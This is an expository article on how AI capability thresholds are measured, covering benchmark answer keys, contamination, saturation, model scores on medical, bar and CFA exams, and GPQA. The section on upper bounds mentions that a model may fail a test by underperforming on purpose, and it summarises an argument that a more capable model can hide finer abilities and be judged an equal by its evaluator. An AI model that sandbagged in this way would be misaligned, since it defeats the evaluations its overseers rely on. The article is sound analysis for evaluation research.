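# Measuring AI capability thresholds when human graders can no longer verify answers

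## What a capability threshold is and how a test locates it

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability, such as passing the bar examination or doing a day of a programmer's work without help. People want to know when AI systems reach it, or to base a decision on whether they have. For a long time, people tested AI systems for these levels much as schools test pupils, by writing questions, settling the right answers and setting a pass mark. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, have made that method harder to use, because the best of them now score near the top of many tests and produce some work that experts cannot mark with any confidence.

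### From a set of tasks to a date

A claim that AI reached level X in month Y depends on several components. Consider a hypothetical claim that AI reached the level of a newly qualified doctor in a particular March. The testers need a set of tasks, such as 200 exam questions. They also need an answer key, the list of answers the test treats as correct, or a grader for essays and other free-form work. The grader may be a person or an AI judge, a language model that marks another model's output. The testers then measure how people perform on the same tasks and use this human baseline to set a pass mark, perhaps the median candidate's score. Finally, they need a dated series of models in which January's model falls short of the pass mark and March's reaches it. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the core of this process (dataset, answer key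 and grading) as the standard in machine learning, where such a test is called a benchmark.

The answer key deserves the most suspicion. Ground truth is what is actually correct, even if the key or a grader has it wrong, and a key is someone's attempt to record it. Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* gives the example of fraud detection. Analysts label a batch of transactions once, and testers then compare any model's predictions with those labels, which include the analysts' mistakes. These mistakes hardly matter while models are much worse than analysts, because the models make far more errors than the key contains, but they matter a good deal when scores are near the maximum. If 3% of the labels are wrong, a flawless model scores 97%, and a model that reproduces the analysts' mistakes can score higher.

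Free-form work has no answer key, so testers often report grader agreement, which is how often independent graders give the same verdict on the same work. High agreement is some evidence that the verdicts are correct, but graders can share an error, as two doctors can when they learned from the same textbook.

The baseline is also a problem, mostly because it depends on who took the test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI system, and proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) objects that in practice researchers tend to use whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students and collaborators, so "human-level" means something different from one benchmark to the next. The dates in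 a series show when testers ran a model that passed, which may be well after an untested model could have passed. Developers also change their models every few weeks, which *Frontier Lag* (2026) lists among the reasons such measurements are hard to reproduce.

Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, can also make a test score misleading. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) counts paraphrases, translations and online discussions of the questions as contamination, as well as exact copies. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested for exact copies by giving four base models (models not yet tuned into assistants) a test question and letting them keep writing after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, though none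 of these appeared in its input. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including the typo "examble" in one of them, and 35% of GPQA-Main, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Qin and colleagues marked every recited item wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and the model dropped from first to last of the four. The corrected average may be too low, because the model might have solved some of those items anyway, or too high, because the method detects only word-for-word recitation.

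Then there is saturation, the state of a test on which the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned the idea into a number. They take the gap between the best and the fifth-best model and divide it by the gap's standard error, which is roughly how far luck with the questions could move it. Calling the result R, they compute an index:

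S = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap between the best and fifth-best scores is small compared with the noise. It uses the square root of the number of questions, rather than the number itself, so that very large tests don't dominate. On a test of 400 questions, a best score of 95% and a fifth-best of 93% give a ratio of gap to noise, R, of about 0.27 and an index of 0.93, which is classed as very high. If the fifth-best model scores 80%, the index is about 0.11.

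By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks Akhtar and colleagues studied show high or very high saturation. That count depends heavily on how the index counts questions. Counting all 400 questions lowers the first example from 0.93 to about 0.24, and the researchers found that fewer than one benchmark in five stayed in the same class after that change, though the ranking of benchmarks barely moved. The index also does not distinguish models bunched at 95% from models bunched at 30%, and they call the latter case stagnation. A test on which models have reached the human baseline may also still separate those models well.

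A test may not measure the ability it is said to measure. The degree to which it does is called its construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the validity of tests in 445 articles from leading conferences, and warns that where validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading. For example, *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes how a policy of always guessing raises a model's marks on multiple-choice medical questions but makes it worse at supporting clinical decisions. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, a position paper by Jo and Wilson (2025), argues that a score is an inference about ability, which rests on a theory of what it means to be able to do the task. Testers usually leave that theory unstated.

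### Solving, checking and recognising an error

Answer keys depend on people's ability to solve a task, and graders depend on their ability to check an answer. People can lose these abilities at different times. For example, nobody can find the two prime factors of a sufficiently large number by hand, but anyone with patience can multiply two proposed factors and check whether the product matches the number.

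Graders can lose the ability to check a full solution while still being able to check a single step. Most people can mark a first grader's arithmetic, as Huyen notes, but few can mark a solution at doctoral level. Sometimes the obstacle is time more than skill. A grader may have to read a whole book to check a fluent summary of it. Marro and colleagues use the example of a 50-page proof. A mathematician may be unable to certify all of it but still be able to say whether one disputed step follows from the step before.

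That narrower ability is recognising a specific error once somebody points to it. Suppose a long argument relies on the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. A critic replies, "try n = 40". The result is 1,681, which is 41 × 41, so the reader can see that the claim is false without judging the rest of the argument. Marro and colleagues call this a witness, a specific, locally checkable piece of evidence that an answer is wrong. Failing test cases and internal contradictions also qualify. A valid witness proves the answer wrong, but an answer may still be wrong if critics haven't found one. Some fields offer few witnesses. For example, no excerpt of an answer can settle whether a drug will harm a patient in ten years.

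Marro and colleagues give the name "post-comprehension regime" to the situation in which present methods of benchmarking can no longer measure significant improvement in the best models. In that regime at least one of four conditions holds:

- People cannot reliably write questions at the frontier of what models can do.
- People cannot confirm reference answers, even when a model proposes one.
- People cannot feasibly judge whole answers.
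- People cannot tell hard questions from defective ones, so labels of difficulty lose their meaning.

Each condition removes something the test needs. The test needs frontier questions for a useful task set, confirmed answers for a key, and people who can judge whole answers as graders. The condition about defective questions is easy to underrate, because if a model scores 40% and nobody can tell hard questions from ambiguous ones, the other 60% may be too hard for the model or may have no right answer. Software that checks proofs or runs code eases several of these problems, but someone must still confirm that the formal statement means what its author intended.

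Marro and colleagues argue that human graders have already begun to lose the ability to verify models' answers, and they cite mathematics as evidence. Models took about three years to pass 90% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems from 2021, whereas Grok-3 scored 93.3% on the problems of AIME 2025, an American school competition, as soon as they came out. This speed shows that tests quickly become too easy, but it is weaker evidence that people cannot write harder ones. How close graders are to losing this ability surely differs by field. Marro and colleagues propose a protocol in which models criticise one another's answers and people judge only the disputed points, which is one of several attempts to work without a trusted answer key.

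### Skill that graders can and cannot see

Manheim argues in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that whether anyone notices superhuman skill depends on the field. His strongest example is chess. In 1970 a tester could have asked grandmasters to grade a program's moves, and for decades the grades would have matched the programs' real strength. By the late 1990s this method would have begun to fail, because the moves grandmasters prefer are not always the moves that win. A decade later the grades would have been meaningless. Chess avoided this problem because programs can be ranked by the results of their games against each other, without anyone judging the moves. According to Manheim, those results also show that programs did not pull far ahead of the best humans until about ten years after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

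Medicine has no such tournament. Imagine a model that finds a cancer on a scan in which no radiologist can see one. The key, which radiologists wrote, records a false alarm, and the better model gets the lower score. The patient's later diagnosis would vindicate it if somebody went back to look, which Manheim doubts anyone would. He thinks treatment is worse still: doctors would reject a prescription that contradicts their training, and so would never learn that it was the better one. This seems to me too strong as it stands for treatments that

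 a randomised trial could compare, since a trial counts survivors and needs no doctor's opinion of the prescription. But somebody has to think the strange prescription worth a trial.

Driverless cars are an intermediate case. Accident counts measure their safety objectively, and Manheim considers them already safer than human drivers. But because the cars are held to speed limits, nobody finds out whether they would stay safe at speeds no human could manage, so the full size of their advantage is unknown.

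### Lower and upper bounds

One verified success is enough to set a lower bound, which is evidence that a model can do at least that much. If a model breaks into a test server, it can break into servers like that one. Verification has to rule out blind guesses, which succeed a quarter of the time on a question with four options, and recited answers, which prove only recall. A single success also doesn't show how often the model would succeed again.

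To set an upper bound on a model's capability, testers need tasks that the model is known to fail. A perfect score can't provide that bound, because a model that has just reached the top of the test and a model far beyond it would both get one. The evaluation group METR ran into this problem when measuring time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR brackets a model between tasks it solves and tasks it fails. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

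Failures are weaker evidence than successes, even when there are many of them. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common kind of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts, so the original score was low because of the setup. A model may also fail because a website's robot check stopped it, or because it underperformed on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that present methods cannot establish upper bounds on capability. That is right if a bound has to be certain, but a failure that persists through months of determined effort by skilled testers is some evidence that the model lacks the capability.

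Mahran (2026) proves a similar result in *What Lies Beyond Perception* and locates the limit in the evaluator. Suppose a model can draw every distinction its evaluator can, and some finer ones. It can answer as if the finer ones did not exist, and the evaluator will judge it an equal. A model that misses a distinction the evaluator draws must give the same reply in both cases, and enough probing will expose it. Passing therefore establishes a minimum for the model's ability but no maximum, and only an evaluator that draws finer distinctions can raise that minimum. The proof concerns the ability to tell things apart, which is necessary but not sufficient for success at a task.

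Upper bounds matter because companies have tied decisions to them. In AI developers' safety policies, a capability threshold is a level at which a model could cause severe harm without new safeguards, for instance by helping a novice make a biological weapon. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found such thresholds in nine of the twelve policies then existing. If a model crosses one, the company is committed to tightening security or restricting use, and in some policies to a halt. To avoid these measures, a company has to argue that its model's capabilities have an upper bound below the threshold. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also relies on upper bounds, because signatories must define at least one tier of risk that the model has not reached. Developers already find this hard to show. According to the *International AI Safety Report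 2026*, several announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a threshold had been crossed.

Most of those thresholds lie at levels that human experts understand. But according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on November 30, 2026, to limit how far AI may exceed human capabilities and to have safeguards in place before systems cross each successive threshold. No human baseline can set the pass mark for thresholds above human capabilities.

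## Scores on medical, law and finance licensing examinations

A licensing examination sets a threshold, the score a person must reach to practise a profession. Researchers have repeatedly compared models with the passing scores on three examinations. Doctors in the United States must pass the three steps of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) to practise without supervision. Law graduates in many US states take the Uniform Bar Examination. Investment professionals can take the three levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) programme, which leads to a respected qualification but not a licence. The studies below used practice papers, sample questions and question banks instead of live sittings, which explains some of their disagreements.

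### The medical examination

To pass the USMLE, a candidate must answer about 60% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, though the exact mark varies from year to year. Researchers test models either on official practice questions from the National Board of Medical Examiners or on MedQA, an unofficial collection in the same style with 1,273 test questions. They usually choose the four-option version of MedQA, and they apply the 60% mark to both tests.

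Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, tested the original ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5, on about 350 official sample questions from June 2022, excluding those with images. Two physicians independently marked each reply as accurate, inaccurate or indeterminate, and a third settled their disagreements. Excluding indeterminate replies, ChatGPT scored 55.8%, 59.1% and 61.3% on the three steps, which Kung and colleagues describe as at or near the pass mark. If indeterminate replies count as wrong, as a blank would in a real examination, the scores fall to 36.1%, 56.9% and 55.7%, and ChatGPT fails all three steps.

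ChatGPT's scores also depended on which questions it was given. *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?* reports 58% to 64% on the examiners' free practice questions but only 42% to 44% on two 100-question samples from AMBOSS, a question bank for medical students. *Analyzing Question Characteristics Influencing ChatGPT’s Performance in 3000 USMLE®-Style Questions* reports 57.7% on 3,000 AMBOSS questions for Step 2, compared with 42% on the first paper's Step 2 sample. A sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so chance can explain only part of that gap.

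In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) tested a version of GPT-4 without vision on 2,173 official self-assessment questions and checked its choices against the key. It scored 83.8% when the prompt contained only the question and 86.7% when it also included five solved examples. GPT-3.5 scored 49.1% and 53.6% under the same conditions.

Several models have a claim to be the first to reach the 60% pass mark on MedQA. OpenAI's Codex scored 60.2% in 2022, according to earlier results that Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) collected for comparison in *From Small to Large*. Researchers got such models past the mark by sampling many step-by-step answers to each question, as *Aligning Large Language Models for Clinical Tasks* (2023) describes. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) reports that Google's Flan-PaLM scored 67.6% in December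 2022, or 62.0% on the harder version with five options. Yet *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) calls Google's Med-PaLM, which scored 67.2%, the first model to pass, and Kung and colleagues say the same of ChatGPT.

Med-PaLM 2, a later Google model with medical training, reached 86.5% in May 2023, half a point below the 87% that Nananukul and Kejriwal list for human experts. GPT-5 scored 95.6% in *Benchmarking GPT-5 for biomedical natural language processing* (2025) and averaged 95.2% on official practice questions in *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (Florea, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In October 2026, *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* reported 98% for GPT-6 Luna Decisions and 99% for Jev 1.14.

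| Model | Result published | Test form | Score (pass mark about 60%) | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 2022 | MedQA | 60.2% | Answer key |
| Flan-PaLM | December 2022 | MedQA | 67.6% | Answer key |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | February 2023 | Official sample questions, no images | 36–57% or 56–61% by step | Two physicians |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Official self-assessment | 83.8–86.7% | Answer key |
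| Med-PaLM 2 | May 2023 | MedQA | 86.5% | Answer key |
| GPT-5 | September 2025 | MedQA | 95.6% | Answer key |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen 3.7 Plus | November 2026 | MedQA | 94.7% | Answer key |
| Jev 1.14 | October 2026 | MedQA | 99% | Answer key |

### The bar examination and the 90th percentile

The Uniform Bar Examination has a maximum of 400 points. Half come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from six essays and two written practical tasks. Most of the states that use it set the passing score at 270.

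When OpenAI launched GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, it announced a score "around the top 10% of test-takers" on a simulated bar examination (quoted in Tech Brew, 2024). The score was 298, with 158 from the multiple-choice half and 140 from the written half. Katz and colleagues, who ran the simulated examination, reported 297 in a separate paper. GPT-3.5 had scored around the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates, so the improvement was large by either figure.

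GPT-4's reported percentile on the bar exam has a weaker basis than its score. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that OpenAI's technical report gives no source for the percentile, although it documents the percentiles for other examinations and calls its estimates conservative. Katz and colleagues mention the 90th percentile in a footnote and refer to an online chart. The body that writes the examination publishes no percentiles. Illinois used to publish charts for its own similar examination, and its February 2019 chart puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

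February candidates are a poor comparison group for GPT-4's bar examination score because most of them have already failed the examination in July. In Illinois, 426 of the 710 people who took it in February 2021 were repeating it. The median score in the state's charts was about 264 in February and 282 in July. GPT-4's score falls to about the 68th percentile when compared with the July candidates.

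Roughly 23% of July candidates are repeating the examination as well, so Martínez went on to estimate how first-time candidates score. He assumed that their totals follow a bell curve with a mean of 287.6, which is twice the published first-time average on the multiple-choice half, and worked out its width from pass rates in New York. On that curve GPT-4 is at the 62nd percentile. The pass mark of 270 is at the 31st, so 69 of every 100 first-time candidates pass. GPT-4 beats 62 of the 100, and 31 of those 62 failed. It therefore beats 31 of the 69 who passed, or 45%. (The paper's abstract says 48%, the figure its table gives for a round score of 300.)

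| GPT-4's percentile among | Whole examination | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90 | about 95 | about 69 |
| July candidates | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time candidates | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| Those who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

Which row is right depends on the claim. According to Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez told a bar association course that first-time candidates are generally the fairest comparison, and that those who passed are the right group for a comparison with lawyers. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers reject his conclusion. The move from February to July is hard to dispute, because most February candidates had failed their previous attempt, which nobody would assume from the phrase "top 10% of test-takers". Restricting the group to those who passed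 is a larger step, because removing everyone who failed lowers the percentile of every score. A candidate with exactly 270 is a qualified lawyer but ranks at the bottom of that group.

Katz and colleagues marked GPT-4's essays themselves, which creates a different problem for the 140 points for written work. Official graders train for the job, follow a detailed rubric for each question, and practise on 30 anonymous essays until their marks agree. Katz and colleagues are experienced in law but reported no training as bar examiners, used no official rubric, and compared the essays with "representative good answers" from Maryland whose scores are unknown. They then gave blinded samples to independent lawyers, who awarded the same marks or higher. Martínez calculates that if the true written score were 9 points lower, GPT-4 would drop from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time candidates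 on the written half.

Even so, GPT-4 passed with 28 points to spare. Its written score would have to fall from 140 to below 112, a level that about 96% of first-time candidates exceed, before its total dropped under 270. When Martínez reran the multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 answered 75.6% correctly, against 75.7% in the original study. His re-analysis, first posted in May 2023, two months after GPT-4's launch, contradicts the claim that it scored in the top 10%, but not that it passed.

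### The three CFA levels

Level I of the CFA programme has 180 standalone multiple-choice questions with three options each. Level II has 88 multiple-choice questions, grouped by case description. Level III combines case-based multiple-choice questions with written answers. The CFA Institute does not publish past papers or pass marks, so researchers have had to find substitutes for both.

Callanan, Mbakwe and colleagues (2023), in *Can GPT models be Financial Analysts?*, used five mock CFA exams for Level I and two for Level II, and estimated the pass marks from scores that candidates had reported on Reddit. The estimated pass marks are 70% overall and at least 60% in each topic for Level I, and 60% overall and at least 50% in each topic for Level II. ChatGPT scored 58% to 63% on Level I and 46% to 48% on Level II, so it failed both by these marks, although one table in the paper lists some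 of its Level I results as passes.

Accounts of GPT-4's result conflict. It passed Level I with every prompting method the researchers tried, scoring 73% to 75%. On Level II it scored 57.4% when asked for an answer directly, an outcome Callanan and colleagues call unclear. Under their own rule it failed, because its total was below 60% and its scores for ethics, economics and portfolio management were all below 50%. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4 passed Level II with 61.4% and no topic below 50%.

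In *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025) summarise this earlier work as a failure on Level II, but their table of outcomes lists a pass. In their own rerun, GPT-4 scored 55.7% on Level II with direct answers and 69.9% with step-by-step reasoning, which shows how both outcomes are possible. It failed Level III, averaging 62% against an estimated pass mark of 63%.

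Patel and colleagues assembled 980 CFA practice questions in December 2025: 540 for Level I, 176 for Level II and 264 for Level III. The questions for the first two levels came from the CFA Institute's practice material, and a commercial firm supplied the mock papers for Level III. The researchers marked multiple-choice answers with a key and had OpenAI's o4-mini mark the written answers, giving it a reference answer and a marking rubric. All six newer models passed all three levels. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored highest on Level I with 97.6% (the abstract mistakenly assigns this figure to Level II), and GPT-5 scored highest on Level II with 94.3%. The table gives scores with step-by-step prompting, which differ slightly from these top scores.

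| Model (version) | Level I (pass: 70%) | Level II (pass: 60%) | Level III, choice / written | Level III average (pass: 63%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (January 2024) | 64.4% | 48.3% | 52.3% / 44.4% | 48.4% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 80.9% | 69.9% | 65.9% / 58.1% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 90.6% | 73.9% | 68.9% / 66.7% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 96.7% | 92.6% | 75.0% / 71.8% | 73.4% |
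| Gemini 3.0 Pro (November 2025) | 97.0% | 92.0% | 80.3% / 92.0% | 86.2% |

The Level III scores deserve the most caution. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that AI judges tend to favour long answers, and Gemini 3.0 Pro's written score rose from 86.6% to 92.0% when it was prompted to show its reasoning. In a 2024 study, GPT-4o scored only 46.2% on written answers, 20 points lower than in Patel and colleagues' tests, which used newer exam papers and possibly a newer version of the model. Level II scores also vary between studies. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (2025) reports 59.55% for GPT-4o, half a point below a pass, while Patel and colleagues found 72% to 74%.

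### Reading a date off a series

A series of scores first gives a bracket. GPT-3.5 failed the bar examination and GPT-4 passed it, so the crossing lies between the releases of the two models, which were a few months apart. To name a date inside a bracket, one has to assume how scores rose between the models tested. If they rose in a straight line, an error in a score or in the pass mark moves the date by a simple amount:

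shift in months = 12 × error in points ÷ points gained per year

An error of 5 points moves the date when scores reach a threshold by 3 months if scores are rising by 20 points a year, and by 15 months if they are rising by 4 points a year.

The medical scores have risen at both kinds of speed. Between Flan-PaLM in December 2022 and Med-PaLM 2 in May 2023, the best MedQA score rose by 18.9 points in five months, or about 45 points a year. From Med-PaLM 2 to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, it rose by 9.1 points in 27 months, or about 4 a year. The expert score of 87% falls in this slow stretch. On a straight line, models reached it around the middle of 2023. If a better sample of experts had scored 92%, the date would be autumn 2024. (The slower rise doesn't show that progress slowed. A model with 87% has only 13 points left to gain, and GPT-5 made about a third as many mistakes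 as Med-PaLM 2.)

Whether a model has passed an exam can depend on an uncertain pass mark. Some CFA candidates reported passing Level I with 60.8% in June 2019, while estimates of the average pass mark for February 2021 are around 71%. ChatGPT's best Level I score in a 2023 study was 63%, which would pass by the first figure and clearly fail by the second. The choice of comparison group also affects when a model is judged to have crossed a threshold. GPT-4 scored above the median bar candidate in March 2023, but below the median of those who passed, so if that higher median is the threshold, a later model was the first to cross it.

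The choice of prompt can change the date when a model first passes an examination by more than a year. In tests by Patel and colleagues, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 passed CFA Level II with step-by-step prompts. With direct answers, the first model to pass was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, 14 months later. Martínez found a comparable effect on the bar examination's multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 got 70.9% right when told only to answer the question, and 79.5% when given a description of the examination and solved examples. Those scores correspond to the 48th and 82nd percentiles among people who passed.

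Contamination pushes threshold dates earlier, though perhaps not by much here. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the answer options of a medical question and asked them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions, which suggests that they had seen many of them before. On average, models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of the others. If the whole 7.4-point difference came from memory, it would add about 2 points to a top model's total, since it applies to only a quarter of the questions. Those 2 points would move the date by about a month when scores rise by 20 points a year and by half a year when they rise by 4. This estimate could be too high, because easy questions are easier both to answer and to reconstruct, or too low, because a model may remember an answer without being able to reproduce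 the question.

The choice of models can matter more than any of this. Nananukul and Kejriwal also tested fourteen models on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance examinations, for which they give expert accuracy as 90%. The best model scored 83.8% in September 2026, so they conclude that models have not reached expert level on it. But *Benchmarking GPT-5 for biomedical natural language processing* had already reported 90.0% for GPT-5 a year earlier, and *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* gives 93% for the best system in October 2026. Someone who read only the September tests would place the date when models reached expert level at least a year too late.

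### From passing to competence

A licensing examination tests only a few of the skills a professional needs. Examiners can infer the rest from a pass because people tend to learn these skills together. Someone who can pick the right diagnosis from a list, for example, has usually spent years in lectures and on wards, and has also learned to take a history, examine a patient and notice when something is wrong. A model may have learned the tested skills without the others, so the same score is weaker evidence that it has the others.

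Nananukul and Kejriwal gave twelve models the same medical questions with and without the answer options. Without the options, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and the two models with special medical training lost the most. An AI judge compared the free-text answers with the key, and a veterinarian who reviewed 50 of its verdicts agreed with 49, so bad marking probably doesn't explain the drop. But some questions have more than one defensible answer once the options are gone, and people would do worse without options too. The study gives no human scores for that version, so it cannot show how much of the drop is specific to models. It does show that a model's multiple-choice score is not a reliable measure of what it can produce unaided.

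The version of GPT-4 that Nori and colleagues tested could not see images, yet it correctly answered about 70% of the self-assessment questions that referred to one, and up to 80% on a smaller official sample. One question asks for the cause of a man's heartburn and refers to a photograph of his oesophagus. GPT-4 chose correctly from the written history, because the most common cause of such heartburn was among the options. Examiners include such questions partly to test whether a doctor can read an image, which GPT-4 did not have to do. Florea and colleagues tested this skill directly on GPT-5, which can process images. GPT-5 got high marks on the practice papers but only 44% on questions about brain tumour scans and 52% to 64% on mammograms, where specialised systems exceed 80%.

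On the bar examination, GPT-4 scored at the 79th percentile of first-time candidates on multiple choice but at the 42nd on the written half. Martínez expects that candidates who do well on one half usually do well on the other. The written half is closer to lawyers' daily work, and GPT-4's below-average marks on law school examinations also suggest that it is weaker at that work than its multiple-choice score implies. Martínez adds that the bar examination covers general principles and not the law of any particular state, and that people take it from memory, while a model has been trained on much of the relevant text. All of these objections except the last also apply to a human candidate's score.

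CFA results vary by topic. Gemini 3.0 Pro got every Level III question on ethics and private markets right but missed 8 of the 12 on performance measurement. All the other models also did poorly on those 12 questions, so the mock paper may partly explain the low scores. A person with these results would still pass, but an employer would probably want to know about the weak topic.

The examinations are still useful, partly because their standards change little. Kung and colleagues report that raw scores on the medical examination have been remarkably stable over ten years, and a panel of qualified analysts helps set the CFA pass mark by judging how hard the questions are. Most AI benchmarks have nothing comparable. Licensing examinations also have large human samples, which allowed Martínez to correct GPT-4's percentile by recalculating its rank among first-time candidates. A comparison with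 a few dozen volunteers would not have allowed this. High scores can also accompany better work outside the examination. In a study by Singhal and colleagues, physicians compared answers to 1,066 medical questions from the public and preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to those of other physicians on eight of nine criteria.

Examiners also write new questions and keep them secret, so letting models take the live exam would largely solve the contamination problem. The studies above got only part of this benefit. Kung and colleagues used questions published after ChatGPT's training data ended, and Patel and colleagues used recent papers behind a paywall, whose questions may still have leaked through online discussions.

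However, new questions would not restore much room for improvement. A score of 99% on MedQA leaves about 13 wrong answers, and in September 2026 all twelve of Nananukul and Kejriwal's main models missed the same 12 questions. Across their four question sets, every model missed the same 107 questions. On 94 of these, at least eight models gave the same answer, which the key marks as wrong.

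## Graduate-level question sets and errors in their answer keys

When eight models agree on an answer that differs from the answer key, either the models share a mistake or the key is wrong. A panel of doctors could usually settle which for a question from a medical licensing exam. That is much harder for the question sets that replaced those exams as the difficult tests for models, because their makers chose questions that few people can answer. The best known are GPQA, which covers biology, physics and chemistry; Humanity's Last Exam, which covers dozens of subjects; and FrontierMath. Reviewers have since found errors in all three, affecting 42% of the problems in FrontierMath.

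### GPQA and its expert baseline

Researchers at New York University and Anthropic released GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) in 2023. Specialists wrote four-option questions in their own fields. AI-Radar, a technology site, reports that writers had to spend at least 30 minutes on each question and choose wrong options that would look plausible to outsiders but not to a specialist. Other specialists in the same field tried to answer the questions, and then skilled people from outside the field tried them with unrestricted access to the web. From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* describes these non-experts as doctoral candidates in other subjects who had an incentive to answer correctly.

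According to LabIndex, an online catalogue of AI benchmarks, experts scored 65% and non-experts 34%. Guessing gives 25%, so non-experts with web access and a good education in another subject beat chance by only nine points. Expert accuracy rose to 74% when the researchers discounted clear mistakes that the experts recognised afterwards. The remaining quarter probably includes both questions that were too hard for the expert and questions whose answer key is wrong, but the score alone can't show how many there are of each.

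The gap between experts and non-experts on GPQA is intentional. The set is designed for studying scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. An experiment on this problem needs supervisors who can't check an answer themselves and an experimenter who knows whether the answer is right. With GPQA, non-experts can act as the supervisors while the experimenter relies on the experts' key. Where the key is wrong, the experimenter will mark a supervisor's good judgment as a failure.

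Most published scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Inside Job's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) describes these as questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. If the makers had applied that rule strictly, experts would score 100% on Diamond. LabIndex gives an expert score of 81.3%, so the makers must have included some questions that one expert missed. The 81.3% is still inflated, because the makers chose questions based on whether those same experts answered them correctly. Inside Job gives 69.7% for experts with doctorates, and many people quote the 65% from the full set. The score a model needs to pass "expert level" on Diamond therefore depends on which of these three figures is used.

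| Model | Date | Diamond score | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 50.4% | AI-Radar |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 53.6% | AI-Radar |
| o1 | Late 2024 | 77.3% | AI-Radar |
| o3 | Announced December 2024, released 2025 | 87.7% | AI-Radar |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 93.2% | There's An AI For That |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 94.4% | There's An AI For That |
| Gemini 4 | October 2026 | 96.4% | LLM Reference |

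The later scores come from two online lists, There's AI For That's *GPQA Diamond* and LLM Reference's *GPQA*. GPT-4o scored below the 65% and 69.7% expert baselines in May 2024, and o1 scored above both later that year. The first model in the table to pass the 81.3% baseline was o3. Test settings could change this order a little. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that one model's Diamond score varied between 74% and 80% depending on the software and settings. That spread is too small to put o1 below 69.7%, but it could bring o1 close to 81.3%. Developers measured many of these scores themselves, which seems to matter less because Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own tests, found that most developers' GPQA scores closely match its results.

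GPQA Diamond is now saturated. In September 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranked first on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard with 95.45%, and Grok 4.6 ranked third with 94.70%, a difference of one or two questions. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models.

### Questions chosen because models failed them

For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), specialists submitted questions with short, definite answers. The organisers put each question to several leading models before human review and rejected those the models answered correctly. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions that the models got wrong, and these went on to human reviewers. In one round reviewers rated the questions for fit and difficulty, and in another the organisers selected the best. The instructions asked for questions with one objectively correct answer, but reviewers did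 not have to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes. After release, the organisers invited the public to report errors. The final exam has 2,500 questions, and an AI judge compares each model's answer with the key.

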